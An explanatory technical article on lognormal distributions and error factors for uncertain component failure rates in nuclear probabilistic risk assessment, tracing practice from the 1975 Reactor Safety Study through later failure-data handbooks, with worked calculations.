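# Lognormal distributions and error factors for uncertain failure rates, from nuclear risk assessment to AI risk models

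## Failure rates, the lognormal distribution and the error factor

An error factor expresses how uncertain engineers are about a failure rate. If an analyst gives a pump a median rate of one failure per 100,000 hours and an error factor of 10, the true rate has a 90% probability of lying within a factor of ten of that median. Once the analyst also assumes a shape for the distribution, usually lognormal, the median and error factor determine the whole distribution. The practice spread through nuclear engineering after the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described as a watershed for risk assessment in the industry. People who model very different hazards, including those from artificial intelligence, now express their estimates in much the same form.

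### What a probabilistic risk assessment computes

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that combines the probabilities of individual failures into the probability of an accident. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) breaks risk down into what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. For a reactor, analysts start from an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often it happens. They draw the plant's possible responses as an event tree, a branching diagram in which each fork represents a safety system working or failing. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. As the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains, a sequence's frequency is the initiating event's frequency multiplied by the probabilities of the failures along the path, and the core damage frequency is the sum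 over all sequences that end in a damaged core.

What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives the NRC's subsidiary goal for core damage as a frequency below 10⁻⁴, or less than once in 10,000 years of running a reactor. Analysts can also estimate how much radioactivity would escape and whom it would harm, but each step adds uncertainty. The NRC considers the uncertainties in the core damage calculation relatively small, but even there it expects the answer to be a distribution of values.

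The probability at each fork of the event tree usually comes from a fault tree, a logic diagram showing which combinations of failures make a system fail. The basic events at the bottom of the diagram are single failures, such as a pump not starting, and each has its own probability. For some basic events, this is a demand failure probability, the chance that a component fails when it is called on to act. For others, it comes from a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation or standby. If the rate λ is constant, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

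As an example with invented figures, suppose a backup cooling system draws water through one valve and has two pumps. Either pump is enough on its own, and the pumps must run for 24 hours.

- The valve fails to open with probability 0.0001.
- Each pump fails to start with probability 0.001. It also has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which over 24 hours makes a probability of 0.00024. Added together, these give 0.00124 per pump.
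- The system loses both pumps with probability 0.00124 × 0.00124, or about 0.0000015.
- The system fails if the valve fails or both pumps fail, so its failure probability is about 0.0001015.

The additions ignore the tiny chance that two of the listed failures happen together. QuantEcon's worked lecture *Fault Tree Uncertainties* calls this shortcut the rare-event approximation, and it causes little error here. The multiplication can cause a larger error because it treats the pumps as independent. A failure of their shared power supply, or a maintenance mistake repeated on both pumps, can disable both at once. A shared fault with a probability of only 0.0001 would roughly double the answer.

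### Why each input gets a distribution

That calculation used a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for the pump as if it were known. But nobody can measure a failure rate directly, as Britton, Al Hassan and Ring point out in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, written for aerospace engineers at NASA. Analysts infer it from the number of failures in a known exposure time, and reliable components rarely fail. A pump with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour fails about once in eleven years of continuous running. Its owner could easily see either no failures or two in a decade, and those counts would give very different estimates of the rate. When a plant has so few failures on record, analysts turn to databases on similar equipment or to engineers' judgement, though it is uncertain how well either applies to the plant's own equipment.

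So the analyst describes each input by a distribution as well as a single value, and carries the distributions through the fault tree, usually by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each uncertain input, calculates the system's failure probability from those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution for that probability, from which the analyst can read a median, a mean or a 95th percentile.

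A spread of values can represent either variability or state-of-knowledge uncertainty, and the arithmetic is the same for both. If fifty plants own the same model of pump, and some pump silty river water while others pump clean water, the pumps' true failure rates differ. That spread is variability, and more data would describe it better but not reduce it. A single pump at one plant has one failure rate, which its owner does not know. The spread of plausible values for that rate is state-of-knowledge uncertainty, and more years of records would narrow it.

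Variability and ignorance are easy to confuse because analysts often use the first as a stand-in for the second. An engineer with no records for a new pump may use the spread across the fifty plants to describe what the new pump's rate could be. The imagined analyst in QuantEcon's lecture does the same, using the spread in published failure histories of similar parts as a guide to the parts in a new system. This is sensible if the new pump resembles a random draw from the fifty, and less so if the plant is unusual. In either case, an engineer who knew the rate exactly would still not know when the pump would fail, because the rate doesn't determine the timing of individual failures.

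### From a range to a lognormal distribution

A positive quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Britton and colleagues recommend the lognormal for failure rates because it allows only positive values and has a long right tail. It also suits the way engineers talk about rates they know poorly. They might say a rate could be "ten times higher or ten times lower", and those two distances are equal on a logarithmic scale but very unequal on an ordinary one.

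The analyst's raw material is often a range, with a low value L and a high value U. If L is the 5th percentile and U the 95th, the interval between them is the 90% range. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate. In a normal distribution the 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations below and above the mean, so

ln L = μ − 1.645σ  and  ln U = μ + 1.645σ.

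Adding the two equations gives μ = (ln L + ln U)/2. The median of the rate is e^μ, and therefore

median = √(LU).

This is the geometric mean of the two ends, the point halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The error factor (EF) is the 95th percentile divided by the median, which for a lognormal equals the median divided by the 5th percentile. Dividing U by √(LU) gives

EF = √(U/L).

An error factor of 1 would mean certainty. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives ln(U/L) = 3.29σ, and since ln(U/L) is twice ln(EF),

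σ = ln(EF)/1.645.

The mean takes one more step. A lognormal rate equals its median multiplied by e^(σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable, and the average of e^(σZ) is e^(σ²/2). Hence

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The mean of a lognormal distribution is always above its median, because the values far out in the right tail raise the average without moving the halfway point.

If an engineer puts a pump's failure rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per hour, the median is √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻⁵ per hour and the error factor is √100 = 10. Then σ = 2.303/1.645 = 1.40, and the mean is 10⁻⁵ × exp(0.98), about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. For a pump that runs continuously, the range is from one failure in 114 years to roughly one a year. The median is one failure in eleven years, and the mean is one in a little over four years.

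### How far the mean moves from the median

The ratio of mean to median depends on the error factor alone, and it grows quickly.

| Error factor | 95th percentile ÷ 5th | σ | Mean ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 63rd |
| 10 | 100 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76th |
| 30 | 900 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 85th |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.80 | 50 | 92nd |

At an error factor of 3, an analyst who confuses the mean with the median makes an error of 25%, which hardly matters in this kind of work. At an error factor of 100, the same confusion changes the answer fiftyfold. The mean rises above the 95th percentile, and so out of the 90% range, when σ²/2 exceeds 1.645σ, that is, when σ exceeds 3.29 and the error factor exceeds about 224. Beyond that point, the analyst believes the rate has less than a 5% chance of exceeding its own mean. The mean then depends almost entirely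 on the extreme tail, about which the engineer who supplied L and U probably had no opinion.

Correcting for expert overconfidence can raise an ordinary error factor above 224. Britton and colleagues warn that when analysts ask experts for 5th and 95th percentiles, the experts tend to give something closer to the 25th and 75th. If the pump's values of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ are really the 25th and 75th percentiles, the median stays at 10⁻⁵, but σ rises from 1.40 to 3.41 and the error factor from 10 to about 275. The mean becomes 3.4 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one failure about every 300 hours, which is implausible for a working pump. An analyst who widens a range to allow for overconfidence therefore has to check what the new tail implies for the mean.

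The gap between mean and median also matters when component failure rates are added. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but this rule does not hold for medians. QuantEcon reworks a 1993 study by Greenfield and Sargent of a hoist at a nuclear waste facility, which fails if any one of fourteen components fails. The error factors are moderate, about 7 for some components and 11 for the rest, but the medians add up to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per year and the means to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. An analyst who added the medians as best estimates would report less than half of the expected failure rate.

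The product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal. Its median is the product of their medians, and its σ² is the sum of their σ² values. For example, if two independent failure probabilities each have an error factor of 10, their product has an error factor of about 26. A sum of lognormals has no such convenient form, so fault trees, which combine sums and products, generally need simulation or another numerical method.

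### Which value to hold fixed

Often the analyst has only a single published figure and chooses an error factor according to how far the source seems to apply. The result then depends on whether the figure is treated as a mean or a median. Britton and colleagues give the example of a published rate of 50 failures per million hours with an error factor of 9. If 50 is the median, the mean is 122 and the 95th percentile is 450. If 50 is the mean, the median is about 20 and the 95th percentile is 184. They report that aerospace analysts typically treat the figure as a mean, often without a strong rationale. When the mean is held fixed, an analyst who raises the error factor because they trust the source less moves most of the distribution towards lower failure rates. Even the 95th percentile begins to fall once the error factor passes about 15.

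They recommend holding the median fixed instead, so that greater uncertainty raises the mean. In their comparison of a proven single design with a redundant alternative built from less reliable parts, the choice of fixed value determines which design looks safer. Whether the median is the right choice depends on where the number came from. Their recommendation seems right for an expert's estimate of a middle value. It is less convincing for a figure calculated by dividing all the failures in a large group of components by their total operating hours. That figure estimates the group's mean, so an analyst who treats it as a median will overstate the risk.

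### Gamma and beta distributions, priors and posteriors

Analysts also model failure rates with the gamma distribution, one of two common alternatives to the lognormal. Like the lognormal, it covers only positive values. It has a shape parameter α and a parameter β, measured in hours, and its mean is α/β. Its upper tail is thinner than the lognormal's, so very high rates contribute less to the mean. When α is below 1, its density rises without limit as the rate approaches zero, and the distribution gives considerable weight to rates far below the mean.

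For demand failure probabilities, the alternative is the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1. It has two shape parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The upper limit matters when failures are not rare. A lognormal with a median of 0.1 and an error factor of 10 has its 95th percentile at 1, so it gives a 5% chance to probabilities above 1. Britton and colleagues, who otherwise use lognormals, switch to a beta distribution for a common-cause failure whose probability they estimate at between 0.1 and 0.4.

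The prior is the distribution, of whatever shape, that an analyst chooses before looking at the component's own record. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the record to give the posterior. It multiplies the prior density at each possible rate by the probability of the observed data at that rate, then rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. Suppose the pump with the range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ runs for 100,000 hours without failing. The probability of that record is 0.90 at a rate of 10⁻⁶, 0.37 at 10⁻⁵ and less than 0.0001 at 10⁻⁴. The posterior therefore loses nearly all of the prior's weight near the top of the range and changes little near the bottom. A gamma prior for a rate or a beta prior for a probability gives a posterior in the same family, and the NRC's 2003 handbook uses both. With a lognormal prior, an analyst has to calculate the posterior numerically. Britton and colleagues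 add that an analyst who accepts the prior and the data ought to accept the posterior, and that one who finds the posterior unbelievable should go back and look at the prior.

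## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975: how ranges became lognormal distributions

The group behind the Reactor Safety Study needed failure rates for pumps, valves, relays, diesel generators and many other components, but there were few reactor records from which to calculate them. Operators had recorded their plants' histories "with little view toward quantitative evaluations", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), Appendix III of the study. So the group estimated a range for each failure rate and turned the range into a lognormal distribution.

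Reliability engineers generally worked with single best values. To justify one for a pump, an engineer looks for records of the same kind of failure in pumps of the same type, manufacturer, specification and working conditions. An exact match is often impossible. By accepting a range, the study group could also use records from equipment that only roughly resembled a reactor's, which gave it far more data.

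### From plotted values to a distribution

The group collected failure rates and demand failure probabilities from the US military, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants. For each component and type of failure, it plotted the values, judged how much weight to give each one, and chose a range that covered about 90% of the points. It rounded both ends of the range to the nearest half power of ten, so each end begins with a 1 or a 3 (10^0.5 is about 3.2). It then treated the two ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which determine a single lognormal distribution.

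Rounding moves an end by at most a quarter of a power of ten, a factor of about 1.8, which is small for ranges whose upper end was generally ten to a hundred times the lower. But rounding also leaves few possible error factors. A range of one power of ten has an error factor of √10, or about 3, and a range of two powers has an error factor of 10. The only possible value between them is 5.6. An error factor of 10 in the study is therefore one of a few standard widths, and rounding ruled out nearby values such as 8 or 12.

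The weights came from the experience of people who worked in reliability and nuclear plant operation. The group printed its main source values alongside the ranges so that readers could judge the ranges. But readers cannot recompute a range from the plotted points alone if it depends on such judgements.

An emergency diesel generator, which powers a reactor's safety systems when the outside supply fails, shows what the procedure produced. The group put the rate at which a running generator fails under emergency load between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻² per hour. The median is therefore

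√(3 × 10⁻⁴ × 3 × 10⁻²) = 3 × 10⁻³ per hour,

and the error factor is √100 = 10. At the median rate, a generator runs for two weeks on average before it fails. At the lower end of the range it runs for about four and a half months, and at the upper end for 33 hours. In an emergency that lasts 24 hours, the probability of failure is about 0.7% at the lower end, 7% at the median and 51% at the upper end. The mean rate is 2.7 times the median, or 8 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is one failure in about five days of running.

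The range for diesels is clearly a judgement about reactors, not the spread of the published industrial values. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's comparison of its ranges with industrial experience, the lowest and highest industrial values for the same failure are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ per hour. The study's median is three times the higher value, and its lognormal distribution gives only about a 22% probability to rates up to 10⁻³. The group may have had good grounds for its higher figures, since emergency loads are demanding and it preferred reactor records wherever it had them.

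### Accuracy to an order of magnitude

The group defended its wide ranges mainly by arguing that results accurate to about an order of magnitude were enough for the study's purpose, which was to assess the risk of accidents to the public.

The study group published a draft in August 1974 and described its later changes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). The estimated probability of a core melt fell from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. For one type of reactor, the group tripled the estimated probability of accidents in which the plant fails to stop the fission process, but found that this did not significantly change the overall probability of accidents. Some estimates of harm changed much more. The average number of predicted cancer deaths and other late cancers rose about sevenfold, mainly because the draft had used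 a wrong value for how quickly weathering removes radioactive caesium. The area from which people would have to move rose tenfold. The group still concluded that reactor risks were small compared with other risks in society.

An error of a factor of ten cannot reverse a comparison between two risks that differ by a factor of a thousand, but it can easily reverse a comparison with a nearby threshold. The NRC's current goal for core damage, 10⁻⁴ per year, is only twice the study's estimate, so an estimate accurate only to an order of magnitude could not show whether a plant meets it. The study group warned that its data might not be detailed or accurate enough for general reliability models.

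Even when a rough result is acceptable, rough inputs may not be accurate enough to produce it. If a system fails whenever any one of its components fails, the component probabilities add up, and a tenfold error in every input produces about a tenfold error in the answer. If a system fails only when two components both fail, the probabilities multiply, and tenfold errors in the same direction produce a hundredfold error. Although the reactors had many redundant parts, the group found that failures of single components dominated the probability that a safety system would fail, and that failures of single systems dominated the most important accident sequences. The study's important results therefore involved few multiplications of uncertain inputs. An analyst whose model multiplies five or six uncertain factors cannot assume that rough inputs will be good enough.

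### How far the sources agreed

The group reported that its sources generally agreed to within one to two orders of magnitude, so it made most of its ranges that wide. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later compiled its own database, it found that published values for the same component and failure mode sometimes differed by perhaps as much as two orders of magnitude.

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent. The group consulted about 50 sources besides nuclear operating experience, but cautioned that not all were independent, because some contained updated versions of figures from others. Two handbooks based on the same Navy test records will agree whether or not Navy pumps behave like reactor pumps. The estimates of human error have a similar weakness. Two specialists estimated the error rate for each task separately and always agreed to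 the nearest order of magnitude, but both worked from the same description of the task.

The sources agreed even less on rare, severe failures. The group listed published estimates of how often a reactor's main coolant piping would rupture, which ranged from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ per plant-year. They differ partly because they did not all refer to exactly the same event. The group described the values as generally similar apart from a few larger deviations, which understates a spread of four orders of magnitude. Records of frequent failures bring different estimates closer together, but nobody has seen such a rupture in a reactor, so estimates of its frequency depend on the method.

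The group also compared its ranges with the records of 17 reactors that had operated throughout 1972. Reactor operators had reported about 700 failures and anomalies for that year, and the group used the 303 that had occurred at these 17 plants and were related to safety. To estimate a failure rate λ for a class of component, the group used

λ = n / (17 × N × 8,760),

where n is the number of failures in the class, N is the average number of such components in a plant, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. It estimated N from average plant statistics and did not count the components at each plant. The samples were small for individual components. Diesel generators accounted for 7% of the failures, which is about 21 events of all kinds, from generators that would not start to generators that shut themselves down for no good reason.

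The usual 90% confidence bounds on these averages were a factor of 3 to 10 wide, narrower than most of the assessed ranges. The group considered the bounds of little use because the averages combined different types of component and different ways of failing. That objection was reasonable, and it supports wider ranges. The comparison with the 1972 records is weaker support for the ranges, because the group had set them mainly from reactor experience where it was available, so some agreement was inevitable. The group added that it could have narrowed the ranges with more accurate nuclear data.

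### One range for a hundred plants

The results were meant to apply to a population of 100 reactors. The group said it used distributions to represent both the differences between these reactors and the uncertainty in its data. Because it used a single range for both purposes, there was no way to tell how much of a distribution's width came from variability between plants and how much came from state-of-knowledge uncertainty about them.

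The two readings have very different implications for the diesel generators. If the whole range is variability, about five of the 100 plants have generators that fail more often than 3 × 10⁻² per hour, and about five have generators that fail less often than 3 × 10⁻⁴. The average over all 100 plants is then quite predictable, because high and low failure rates partly cancel out. If the plants are independent draws from the lognormal distribution, the average has a standard deviation of only about a quarter of its expected value of 8 × 10⁻³.

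Suppose instead that all the plants have the same failure rate and the range expresses uncertainty about what it is. There is then a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 3 × 10⁻² per hour at every plant. The expected rate is still 8 × 10⁻³, but differences between plants no longer average out, so the average over the 100 plants is as uncertain as the rate at any one of them. An analyst can ignore the distinction when calculating the expected number of failures, but not when estimating how wrong the national total could be.

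The group treated failure rates as random variables because it associated them with a population of plants, and it noted that a Bayesian could treat the same distributions as priors. Yet its data contained little direct information about how plants differed, since the reactor statistics were averages over the 17 plants. Much of the width of a range came from differences between sources, such as a military handbook and the records of a chemical works, which differ for many reasons unrelated to differences between reactors. The group reported only that the variability it could observe between plants was "not inconsistent" with the widths of its ranges, and later analysts disputed whether the ranges were wide enough.

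### Whether the range was really 90%

Nobody could have known that a range drawn by eye over a few weighted points covered exactly 90% of the possibilities. The group said this precision was unnecessary because its results changed little if the range covered 85% or 95% instead.

For a single input, the effect of treating the range as 85% or 95% instead of 90% can be checked with the lognormal formulas. On the log scale, the bounds lie 1.645 standard deviations from the median for a 90% range, 1.44 for 85%, and 1.96 for 95%. Changing the percentage leaves the median the same but changes σ and therefore the mean.

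| Upper end ÷ lower end | Mean ÷ median if the range covers 85% | If it covers 90% | If it covers 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 167 | 50 | 16 |

The group's claim holds for the ranges it generally used, which had a ratio of 10 to 100. Reading such a range as an 85% interval instead of a 95% interval changes the mean by less than a factor of two, which is negligible if order-of-magnitude accuracy is enough. The change is almost fourfold at a ratio of 1,000. At 10,000 it is more than tenfold, so an analyst who relies on the claim for a range that wide will get the mean wrong.

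### Why the distribution was lognormal

In Appendix III the group gave a practical reason for using the lognormal distribution, which is that the two ends of a range are enough to determine its two parameters. This made the procedure easy to apply to many components. But many other distributions, including the gamma, also have two parameters, so this reason does not favour the lognormal over them. For more on the choice, the group referred readers to Appendix II, which covers the fault trees.

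For some quantities, the group had evidence about the general shape of the distribution. It used a lognormal for the time a component spends out of service for testing or maintenance, because most jobs finish quickly but a few take much longer. For human error, it cited an analysis of performance data by L. W. Rook, in which results clustered at low error rates, and measurements of how quickly people in a nuclear plant responded to a simulated alarm, which clustered at short times. Other studies had found curves that differed in detail. The group acknowledged that it had too little data to determine the exact shape for nuclear tasks, but argued that the lognormal was reasonable because its overall results were insensitive to the shape. The evidence therefore supports a skewed distribution, but the choice of the lognormal in particular depends on the claim that the shape made little difference.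 *A Comparison of Methods for Uncertainty Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Martz, Beckman and colleagues, later examined the fault trees of an actual plant, where such a claim can be tested.

In section 6.5 of Appendix III, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also compared failure rates directly with the lognormal distribution, by plotting the raw source values for pumps, valves, electrical clutches and diesels against the distributions it had used. The paragraph that introduces the plots gives neither the number of points nor any measure of fit. In it, the Commission warned that the curves would not necessarily be the best fit, because it had drawn them from its assessed ranges and had given more weight to nuclear data than to other data.

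Even a close fit would not have made these plots a strong test. The group had used the same source values to set the ranges that determined the curves, so some agreement near the 5th and 95th percentiles came from the procedure itself. A real test would have to examine how the points fall between those percentiles and especially beyond them, because the mean of a wide lognormal distribution depends heavily on values above the 95th percentile. A set of twenty source values would contain about one such value, which is too few to distinguish a lognormal tail from a thinner or thicker one.

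### Dependent failures and the geometric midpoint

The group also used lognormal distributions for common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several components at once. It had no failure data to plot for these, and in Appendix IV it explained how to put limits on their probability without measurements.

Let A and B be two failures. They cannot both happen more often than the rarer of them happens, so

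P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

This upper limit corresponds to complete dependence, in which the rarer failure never happens without the other. For a lower limit, the group generally multiplied the two probabilities, as if the failures were independent. If one failure has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the other 10⁻², the probability of both lies between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. If the upper limit was too small to matter compared with the failure probability of the whole system, the group did no further analysis. Otherwise, if more analysis produced no better estimate, the group fitted a lognormal distribution to the range, with its median at the geometric midpoint.

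Its worked example concerns two sets of bistable amplifiers, electronic devices that switch when a signal crosses a set level. The system fails if technicians miscalibrate both sets. The probability of miscalibrating either set is 10⁻³, so the lower limit is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ and the upper limit is 10⁻³. The group saw neither strong dependence nor strong independence between the two mistakes, so it used the midpoint:

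√(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵.

This figure is easier to judge as a conditional probability. Dividing it by 10⁻³ gives the chance that the second set is miscalibrated if the first one is, which is about 3%. That chance would be 0.1% if the two were independent and 100% if they were completely dependent. The arithmetic midpoint between the two limits is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which implies a chance of about 50%. Taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale therefore reduces the estimate by a factor of about 16, and the group's only evidence for this choice was that it had no strong reason to expect either extreme.

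The 1972 reactor records allow a rough comparison. The group classified about 10% of the failures as common-mode, and several of these involved calibration. At one plant, all four sensors for low water level were out of adjustment, and the same person had calibrated them. This proportion is not the same as the chance that a second amplifier set is wrong if the first is, and the group regarded its 10% as only an order-of-magnitude figure. But if calibration mistakes also affect the second set about 10% of the time, the midpoint is too low by a factor of three, which is within the study's tolerance and well within the range.

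The mean depends on how wide the distribution is, which the rule does not fully specify. The group placed the 90% bounds "within the range" between the two limits. If the bounds coincide with the limits, the error factor is √1,000, or about 32, and σ is 2.10. The mean is then about nine times the median, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. For the amplifiers, the chance that the second mistake accompanies the first is 3% at the median and 29% at the mean. If the limits enclose 99% of the distribution instead, the mean is 2.5 times the median, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵.

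On the 90% reading, the distribution also gives a 5% probability to values above 10⁻³. These values are impossible if the probability of miscalibrating one set really is 10⁻³, because miscalibrating both sets cannot be more likely than miscalibrating one. The problem grows with the number of redundant components. With three amplifier sets, the lower limit would be 10⁻⁹ and the upper limit still 10⁻³, with a midpoint of 10⁻⁶. A lognormal distribution with this 90% range has an error factor of 1,000 and a mean of about 7 × 10⁻³, seven times the upper limit. The median looks sensible in both cases, so an analyst who reports only medians will not notice the problem.

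### Failure mechanisms missing from the sources

In Appendix IV, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also listed component defects and "possible failure mechanisms not included in the data sources" among the uncertainties that the error spreads helped to cover. A single range therefore had to allow for differences between plants, disagreement between sources and causes of failure that no source had recorded.

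An overlooked mechanism can only add to a failure rate. Widening a lognormal distribution around the same median spreads it equally in both directions on a logarithmic scale, so very low rates also get more weight. The wider distribution still partly allows for overlooked mechanisms, because its mean is higher. Increasing the error factor from 3 to 10 raises the mean from 1.25 to 2.7 times the median, which is about the same effect on the mean as adding an unknown mechanism slightly more frequent than all the known ones together.

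Some of the mechanisms that analysts commonly omitted had larger effects than that. The group gave the example of a closed valve that blocks a system. The valve may have failed, a technician may have closed it for a test, or an operator may have forgotten to reopen it afterwards. Fault trees often left out the last two causes. When the group included them, they sometimes contributed much more to the system's failure probability than hardware faults did. A wider range around the hardware failure rate would not have made up for leaving them out.

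If the simulation draws the failure rates of two pumps separately, a wide range for each does not account for a cause that disables both. The group dealt with this partly through its limits for common-mode failures, and partly through extra calculations in which several components had a high failure rate together, as they might if they came from the same bad manufacturing batch. But it also argued that wide error spreads made any remaining common-mode effects less important, because an effect would have to lie outside the spread to have much impact.

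That argument holds for the reported range but not for the values inside it. Suppose a system has a median failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and an error factor of 10, which gives a 90% range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. Suppose also that the analysts missed a common cause with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. That probability is well inside the range, but adding it would triple the median, raise the mean by about three-quarters, and rule out every value in the lower half of the original distribution.

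## Error factors in data banks and human-error tables after 1975

The Reactor Safety Study group had to plot source values and choose a range for each component, but later analysts could take a failure rate, and often an error factor, from a published table. Some compilers calculated their error factors from failure counts, while others asked experts or applied a fixed rule. All three kinds of error factor appeared in the same form, so a reader could easily mistake one for another.

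### A guide to methods already in use

Demand for risk assessments grew after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979. According to the foreword to the NRC's *PRA Procedures Guide* (1983), two inquiries into the accident encouraged the use of such assessments, and the industry carried them out for the Indian Point, Limerick and Zion plants. The NRC was also considering a programme to require assessments from many more plants. A committee from government, industry and two professional societies oversaw the guide. Its authors began writing in April 1981, had a working draft by July, and revised it after peer review and two conferences.

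The guide's objective was to describe the principal methods then in use. A method's inclusion is good evidence that analysts used it, but not that failure rates follow the distribution it assumes. Later compilers could still cite the guide as a precedent. *Component Failure Data Handbook* (Gentillon, 1991), a set of failure rates prepared for the NRC at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, used lognormal distributions in nearly all cases. Gentillon justified the choice by citing the guide's discussion of the lognormal and earlier uses of the distribution, including in the Reactor Safety Study. The only reason based on the failure rates themselves was that the lognormal suits quantities that vary by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to work on a logarithmic scale, but it doesn't show that the logarithms are normally distributed.

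Some compilers chose distributions other than the lognormal. Tomic (1988), in *Component Reliability Data for Use in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, describes a 1985 Swedish data book that used gamma distributions for failure rates and beta distributions for demand failure probabilities. One of its entries, reproduced in the IAEA's *Survey of Ranges of Component Reliability Data for Use in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1989), covers 18 standby pumps that failed to start 4 times in 784 demands. The mean failure probability is 0.0051 per demand, and the 95th percentile is 0.021. The published parameters imply a 5th percentile of about 0.000004, roughly 1/5,000 of the 95th. A single error factor could not describe both sides of this distribution. The Swedish compilers left out the 5th percentiles because most were very small.

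### From failure counts to an error factor

Gentillon's failure rates came from the Nuclear Computerized Library for Assessing Reactor Reliability (NUCLARR), an NRC database covering equipment failures and human errors. Most of the records for the handbook came from risk assessments of individual plants, and Gentillon used more general sources to fill gaps. Gentillon excluded the 1975 study's figures and preferred raw failure counts, which reduced the risk of counting the same data twice when one publication had borrowed them from another.

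For a single record, the error factor depends only on the number of failures. It is 8.4 for no failures, 3.3 for one, 2.0 for four and 1.3 for fifty. The operating time affects the median but not the error factor, so a component with no failures in a thousand hours has the same error factor as one with no failures in a million hours.

These values are the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median in a chi-square distribution, a form of gamma distribution. Using them as lognormal error factors preserves the upper side of the distribution but changes the lower side. With no failures, the chi-square distribution's median is 116 times its 5th percentile, while the lognormal's is only 8.4 times. Gentillon gave little attention to lower bounds because risk analysts seldom worry about how small a failure rate might be. The change has little effect on a risk estimate, since the mean only moves from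 2.2 to 2.3 times the median. But the true rate could be much lower than the lower end of the resulting range.

When several plants have supplied records, the calculation estimates how much their failure rates differ. Suppose plant i had fᵢ failures in Tᵢ hours. The method first calculates

R = Σfᵢ / ΣTᵢ  and  R₂ = Σ[fᵢ(fᵢ − 1)/Tᵢ] / ΣTᵢ.

R estimates the mean failure rate, and R₂ estimates the mean of the squared rate. The product fᵢ(fᵢ − 1) appears instead of fᵢ² in order to remove the scatter that chance alone would produce. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the average value of f(f − 1) is exactly (λT)². In a lognormal distribution, the mean of the squares divided by the square of the mean is e^(σ²), so

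σ² = ln(R₂/R²),  median = R × exp(−σ²/2),  EF = exp(1.645σ).

Gentillon uses battery charger failures as a worked example. Eleven records contain 32 failures in about 3.3 million hours, which gives R = 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ and R₂ = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. From these values, σ² is 0.52, the median is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the error factor is 3.3.

Multiplying the median by the error factor gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which Gentillon called an upper tolerance bound. The failure rates at 95% of plants should fall below this bound, which does not measure uncertainty about the industry's average. Two of the eleven observed rates are above it, which is not surprising in itself because observed rates scatter more than true ones. But Gentillon noted that many points throughout the handbook lay outside the calculated bounds, particularly above them. One reason is that the method gives most weight to the records with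 the most operating experience, which often had lower failure rates.

The error factor also depends on which records the compiler includes. To illustrate the method, Gentillon added a published estimate and an invented one to the eleven records. The error factor rose from 3.3 to 5.7 and the median fell to 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, while the mean hardly changed.

### Rules for sparse or awkward data

The calculation can produce implausibly small error factors. If two plants happen to have similar observed rates, the calculation may show almost no variation between them, even when each rate is very uncertain. A single record with many failures can also dominate the result. Gentillon considered such results unrealistic for rates meant to apply across the industry, so the handbook's software replaced very low error factors with 1.5. The main text gives the threshold as 1.3, but the notes to the tables give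 it as 1.5. The tables do not mark which error factors the software replaced.

An entry based on one record is easier to misread. Gentillon gave diesel-driven pumps a median failure rate of 0.064 per hour while running, with an error factor of 2.6, based only on the Zion plant. The IAEA survey lists two failures in 33 hours of operation for these pumps at Zion, which fits both figures. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the handbook has 81 records from nine sources and an error factor of 4.5. An analyst who compared only the error factors would conclude that the diesel pumps' failure rate was better known.

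The error factor of 2.6 covers only the random uncertainty in one plant's count, not the differences between plants, which can be large. The survey also gives an estimate from the NRC's Interim Reliability Evaluation Program (IREP), with a mean of 0.0008 per hour and an error factor of 30. If that error factor describes a lognormal 90% range, the upper end is about 0.003 per hour, which is below the lower end of Gentillon's range for the same type of failure, about 0.025 per hour.

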